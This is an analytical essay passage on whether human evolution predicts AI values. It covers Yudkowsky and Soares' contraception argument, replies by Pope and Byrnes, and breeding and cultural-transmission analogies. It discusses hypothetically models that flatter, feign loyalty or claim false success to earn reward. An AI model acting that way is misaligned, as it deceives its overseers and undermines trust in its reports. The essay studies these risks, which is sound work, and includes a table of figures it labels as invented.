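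## What can the human case predict about AI values?

The best-known prediction about AI from human evolution does not involve culture. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception and often want few children or none. A process that rewards one thing can therefore produce minds that want something else, and AI training might do the same.

### Contraception and sweeteners

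Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that people would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. This summary of their argument comes from *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book.

The biological half of the argument is older. Econlib (2010) quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who wrote that people evolved to love sex and then to love the babies that followed, but not necessarily to want babies in advance. This was enough to produce children until contraception let people have sex without having babies. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives sweeteners as a similar example. People who liked sugar got more energy and survived more often, but their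 descendants inherited a liking for sweetness, so people now make sweet things that contain no energy.

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say such substitutes arise because genes can make sweetness rewarding much more easily than a learned concept such as nutrition. They argue that AI training also strengthens whatever produces good scores most easily. Helping users and merely pleasing them earn the same reward in many training examples, so the examples don't determine which of the two a model will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy as a sign that models have learned to please.

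Sycophancy, however, is a somewhat different failure from contraception. If users reward flattery and a model learns to flatter, it has learned what the reward favoured, and the reward is at fault. Natural selection "rewarded" exactly the leaving of descendants, yet people who use contraception show that humans didn't come to want descendants as such. Researchers call the first an outer alignment failure and the second an inner one. Evidence that models exploit bad rewards doesn't show that they would also fail to adopt the intended goal when the reward is good.

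### Why people became kind

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that human kindness is grounds for hope about AI. Evolution made people kind while rewarding only reproduction, but they argue that this depended on conditions AI training lacks. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as a template, which is why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

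Another condition was the genome's small size. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* argues that genes had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making someone a real friend was a simpler way to make him look like one. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate patterns in a model's weights, so this shortcut is less necessary. A model could learn to predict what loyal people say without becoming loyal, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

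The human genome is too small to encode the concept of reproductive success, which helps to explain why people don't pursue it. It is also too small to encode skilled deceit, which helps to explain why some people are sincere. A language model has enough capacity for both. It can represent what its developers want, which removes one obstacle to training it to want the same, but it can also represent when pretending to want it would be advantageous. This difference in capacity doesn't by itself justify either optimism or pessimism about AI values.

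### Was evolution so unsuccessful?

Some critics dispute the example itself. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that it is misleading to say that evolution optimised people for fitness, because fitness measures how strongly selection acts. Evolution selected for particular traits, such as enjoying sweet food, and people still have them. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment*, argues that if success means the number of copies of one's genes, humans have done extremely well, since there are eight billion of them.

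Yudkowsky's side has answers to both. Yudkowsky notes that contraception, not farming, broke the link between human desires and reproduction, and that it arrived late, in a rapid burst of new technology. A long record of success can therefore still be followed by failure. Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, grants that many people care deeply about having children, but says that two nearly matching goals diverge when someone pursues one of them hard enough. Parents would presumably still love a child who replaced her DNA with something better, because they love the child and not the genes she has carried so far.

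Perhaps the main disagreement is over how close a match has to be. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of an AI's goals exactly right. Random guessing would then succeed about once in $2^{100}$ tries, or $10^{30}$. The optimist doubts that the target is so small. She suggests that an imperfect reconstruction of a lost Shakespeare play might still be worth having.

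### A billion updates, then death

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope objects to any use of evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields while its good behaviour fails to follow. Soares had supported this idea by pointing out that humans reached the Moon but also invented condoms.

Pope's explanation of the human case is that evolution wasted nearly everything animals learned. An animal learns all its life, then dies, and its offspring inherit its genes but little of its knowledge. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, the total is

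$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^9$$

Pope estimates that there are about 1.2 billion learning updates per generation, compared with one step of genetic selection. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, it advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The exact rate and lifespan hardly affect the estimate. Counting only 16 waking hours a day, but 28 years per generation, gives 1.18 billion updates. The share of updates that is preserved matters much more, and it is a guess. If that share were one in a billion, culture would be no faster than genetic evolution. Updates are also hard to compare, since a slight change in one person's brain and a shift in gene frequencies across a whole species each count as one.

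Bits may be a better unit. Yudkowsky and Soares say that natural selection could gain only a handful of bits of information per generation. If that means five, culture would have to add 500,000 bits per generation to match Pope's ratio of 100,000 to 1. That is about 62 kilobytes, or some 10,000 words of plain text. A modern society adds far more than that to its knowledge in a generation, so the ratio looks modest today. It is far less certain that a small band of foragers added that much.

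Critics also objected that many animals pass on information without genes, for example by teaching their young. Pope replied that these channels are already full, so they give each generation a fixed advantage rather than a growing one. A simple model shows what he means. If each generation keeps a share $r$ of what the last one knew and adds an amount $g$, its knowledge is

$$K_{n+1} = rK_n + g$$

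and levels off at $g/(1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ that is two lifetimes' worth of learning, with 0.9 it is ten, and with 0.99 it is a hundred. A small improvement in copying can thus have an enormous effect, even if individuals learn no better than before. Pope doesn't explain why only humans improved so much, and says that this wasn't his purpose.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model, not to run millions of small learners and delete them. This seems right about training but less so about models in use, which lose what they learned when a conversation ends, rather like the animals in his account. He also accepts that progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, and claims only that human history isn't evidence that it will.

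His more important point about values is that people today trained in the modern world, not in the Pleistocene. The brain of a woman who takes the pill learned everything it knows from modern life. On this view, she and her distant ancestor are two training runs of a similar learner on different data, so it is unsurprising that they want different things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not find this reassuring, because a system's values may then depend heavily on the details of its data. But developers can at least choose the data, and the experiments that changed pretraining text show that this choice can make a large difference.

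Pope puts the disagreement in terms of Bayes' rule. Let $G$ be the claim that general causes, which would also operate in AI, made human abilities outrun the goals evolution rewarded. How much the human case supports $G$ depends on

$$\frac{P(\text{human outcome} \mid G)}{P(\text{human outcome} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope thinks that the peculiarities of evolution made the outcome nearly certain whether or not $G$ is true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the human case is no evidence for $G$. Suppose someone initially gives $G$ a probability of 20 percent. She should raise it to only 24 percent if she thinks the outcome had an 80 percent chance without $G$, but to 71 percent if she thinks it had a 10 percent chance. The strength of the analogy therefore depends on how well people understand what happened to our ancestors, and there is little evidence about that period.

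### Dogs and bad-tempered hens

Selective breeding may be a closer comparison than natural selection, because breeders decide which behaviour to reward and where the animals live, much as developers choose a model's scoring rules and training text. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would stay approximately loyal as they became cleverer than their owners.

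Training has advantages over breeding, too. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight after each batch of examples. A language model can also describe in detail what people would want from an ideal companion, a concept that a dog's genome doesn't contain. The dialogue's optimist adds that natural selection depended only on which genes survived, while developers can specify billions of desired responses. This denser supervision makes strange drives that happen to score well less likely.

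But the pessimist points out that breeding has also gone wrong. Breeders who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, rather than ones that reproduced less. Those who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay fewer. In both cases the animals met the standard in a way the breeder hadn't considered. The optimist accepts this and concludes that breeders should think harder about what they are selecting for.

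Pessimists reply that models seem good because training has optimised them to seem good to us. An observer of early humans might similarly have thought that they were devoted to reproduction. Optimists answer that a careful observer would have noticed that early humans cared about sex and sugar, and could have predicted what humans would do with technology. This is an argument for studying why a model behaves well, not just how often it does.

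Dog breeding doesn't show what a friendly dog would do if it were clever enough to reshape the world, because nobody has bred such a dog. A superhumanly capable dog might prefer owners who had more time to play with it, and could act on that preference. The friendliness of ordinary dogs is therefore weak evidence about what the same affection would lead to in a far more capable animal.

### A designer who left for 100,000 years

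In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks a modified story still contains a warning. In it, a minor goddess called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa, finds that they do what she hoped, and leaves. Ev stands for future AI programmers, and a human lifetime stands for the training of an AI.

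When Ev returns today, she finds people who care about the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and explore imaginary landscapes without leaving the house. The widespread use of birth control would surprise her more than its invention. Byrnes observes that nobody bids his life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Ev designed everything about these people's drives and still couldn't foresee what they would want. Byrnes doesn't say this must disappoint her, since one can imagine her with many different aims.

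Pope emphasises that humans pass on a great deal of information, and that language models take in a great deal too. Byrnes thinks this leaves out part of what drives cultural progress, which also requires people to judge which ideas are good and to keep building on those they retain. Together, these three steps gave humans options that Ev had never tested. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that public AI models did not have this combination to any significant degree, and he noted that AI had yet to prove a long-standing conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved several, so the capacities he was worried about now seem much less remote.

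He also sees culture moving towards things that satisfy innate drives more directly, such as ice cream, social media and virtual friends. Most people don't want to take cocaine, however rewarding it would be, but a culture may still drift towards such things over many generations. An AI with humanlike social drives might drift in the same way.

Unlike Ev, developers can stay to monitor and correct their AI systems, which is a large advantage. People can also say what they want more easily than they can achieve it. Most people don't know how to make a terrible plague but firmly oppose making one, so an AI could learn this preference before it was able to make a plague. Byrnes takes this optimistic argument seriously but remains mostly pessimistic, because he doubts that people will keep up with AI systems that constantly produce new ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and expect any method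 of growing, rather than designing, a superintelligence to run into this kind of trouble.

### What culture adds

Contraceptives let people have fewer children without making them want fewer. Econlib sets Wright's account beside the economist Robin Hanson's view that young people put off having children because they are seeking status by trying to save the world. In the study of immigrants' American-born daughters, family sizes varied with birth rates in their fathers' countries, which also suggests that culture has an influence.

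So low fertility arose partly because a second inheritance system, culture, changed what people wanted, and not only because evolution selected for one goal and produced another. This suggests that an AI model's values may also hold up well in tests and then change once many models learn from one another's work, even if each is no more capable than before, and that testing models one at a time would miss the change.

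Yudkowsky and Soares accept that culture shaped human values. They think belief in a God who made all people equal helped to end most slavery, and that the outcome might have been different without it. But they argue in *Human Values Are Contingent* that culture had its effects only through human brains, so nobody can make an AI good by raising it like a child. The pretraining corpus weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. A model can learn the case against slavery from abolitionist writing without repeating the history that produced it. But the corpus also includes slaveholders' writing, and pretraining teaches the model to predict both, so something other than prediction has to make it side with the abolitionists.

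The gene-culture models also suggest three more specific predictions about AI values. The first two are inferences from work on people, while the third has some direct support from research on AI.

**Readiness to take on norms may matter more than any single norm.** The AI counterpart of people's general capacity for norms would be a base model that readily adopts whatever standard its fine-tuning presents. To look for it, researchers could teach several base models a rule and, in separate copies, its opposite. These invented figures show how often the models might follow what they were taught:

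| Pattern | Model A, rule | Model A, opposite | Model B, rule | Model B, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General readiness | 80% | 78% | 45% | 43% |
| Particular leanings | 80% | 30% | 30% | 80% |

The first pattern, repeated over many unrelated rules, would support the prediction, and the second would count against it. No experiment discussed so far makes this comparison. The study of trading voyages varied the models' particular leanings, so it couldn't measure general readiness. Fine-tuned models are more likely to accept a user's wrong guess, which suggests that some kind of readiness can change, though agreeing about a fact is not the same as adopting a norm.

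**A norm that lowers a model's reward in later training may persist if the model learns it alongside useful norms.** Gintis's altruistic norm could persist in this way because people could not easily accept only the norms that benefited them. For a model, admitting that a task has failed would lower the reward if, for example, the scoring program gives credit for a plausible pretence of success.

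Suppose a model admits failure 90 percent of the time, and each round of later training lowers the log-odds of admitting failure by 0.05. After 100 rounds, the rate would be about 6 percent. Now suppose the same training also rewards careful checking, and this raises the log-odds of admitting failure by 0.08 per round because the two habits are closely connected in the network. The rate would then climb above 99 percent, even though the reward still directly discourages admitting failure.

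Researchers could test this by teaching one model the norm alone and another the norm together with useful habits, then penalising the norm equally in both. If the norm lasted longer in the second model, that would support the prediction. If it disappeared equally fast, the second model would have done what Gintis thought people cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about the capacity of gradient descent is a reason to expect the latter result.

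Existing evidence is indirect and mixed. Training on insecure code can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, so its habits are evidently connected. But a few examples favouring profit were enough to make a model mostly abandon the fairness charter it had read about. Neither experiment compared a norm learned alone with the same norm learned alongside others.

**Weak leanings may grow through repeated transmission.** Yi Ren and colleagues' proof about self-training implies a version of this for language models. To test it on values, researchers could train several series of models, each model on text from the previous one, and start each series with a different mixture of moral views. If all the series moved towards the same view, and moved faster when each model saw fewer examples, that would be good evidence for the prediction. If each series kept its original mixture, apart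 from random changes, that would count against it.

When models rewrite one another's text in a chain, the text drifts towards particular levels of toxicity, and repeated fine-tuning has changed how regular a model's grammar is. Neither result shows a moral value growing stronger over generations of training. The prediction also depends on how much new human writing enters each corpus. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.8, handshakes rose from 60 percent of greetings until they had almost displaced bows. They settle at 63 percent if half of each new corpus is fresh human text with the original proportions, and at 92 percent if only a tenth is.
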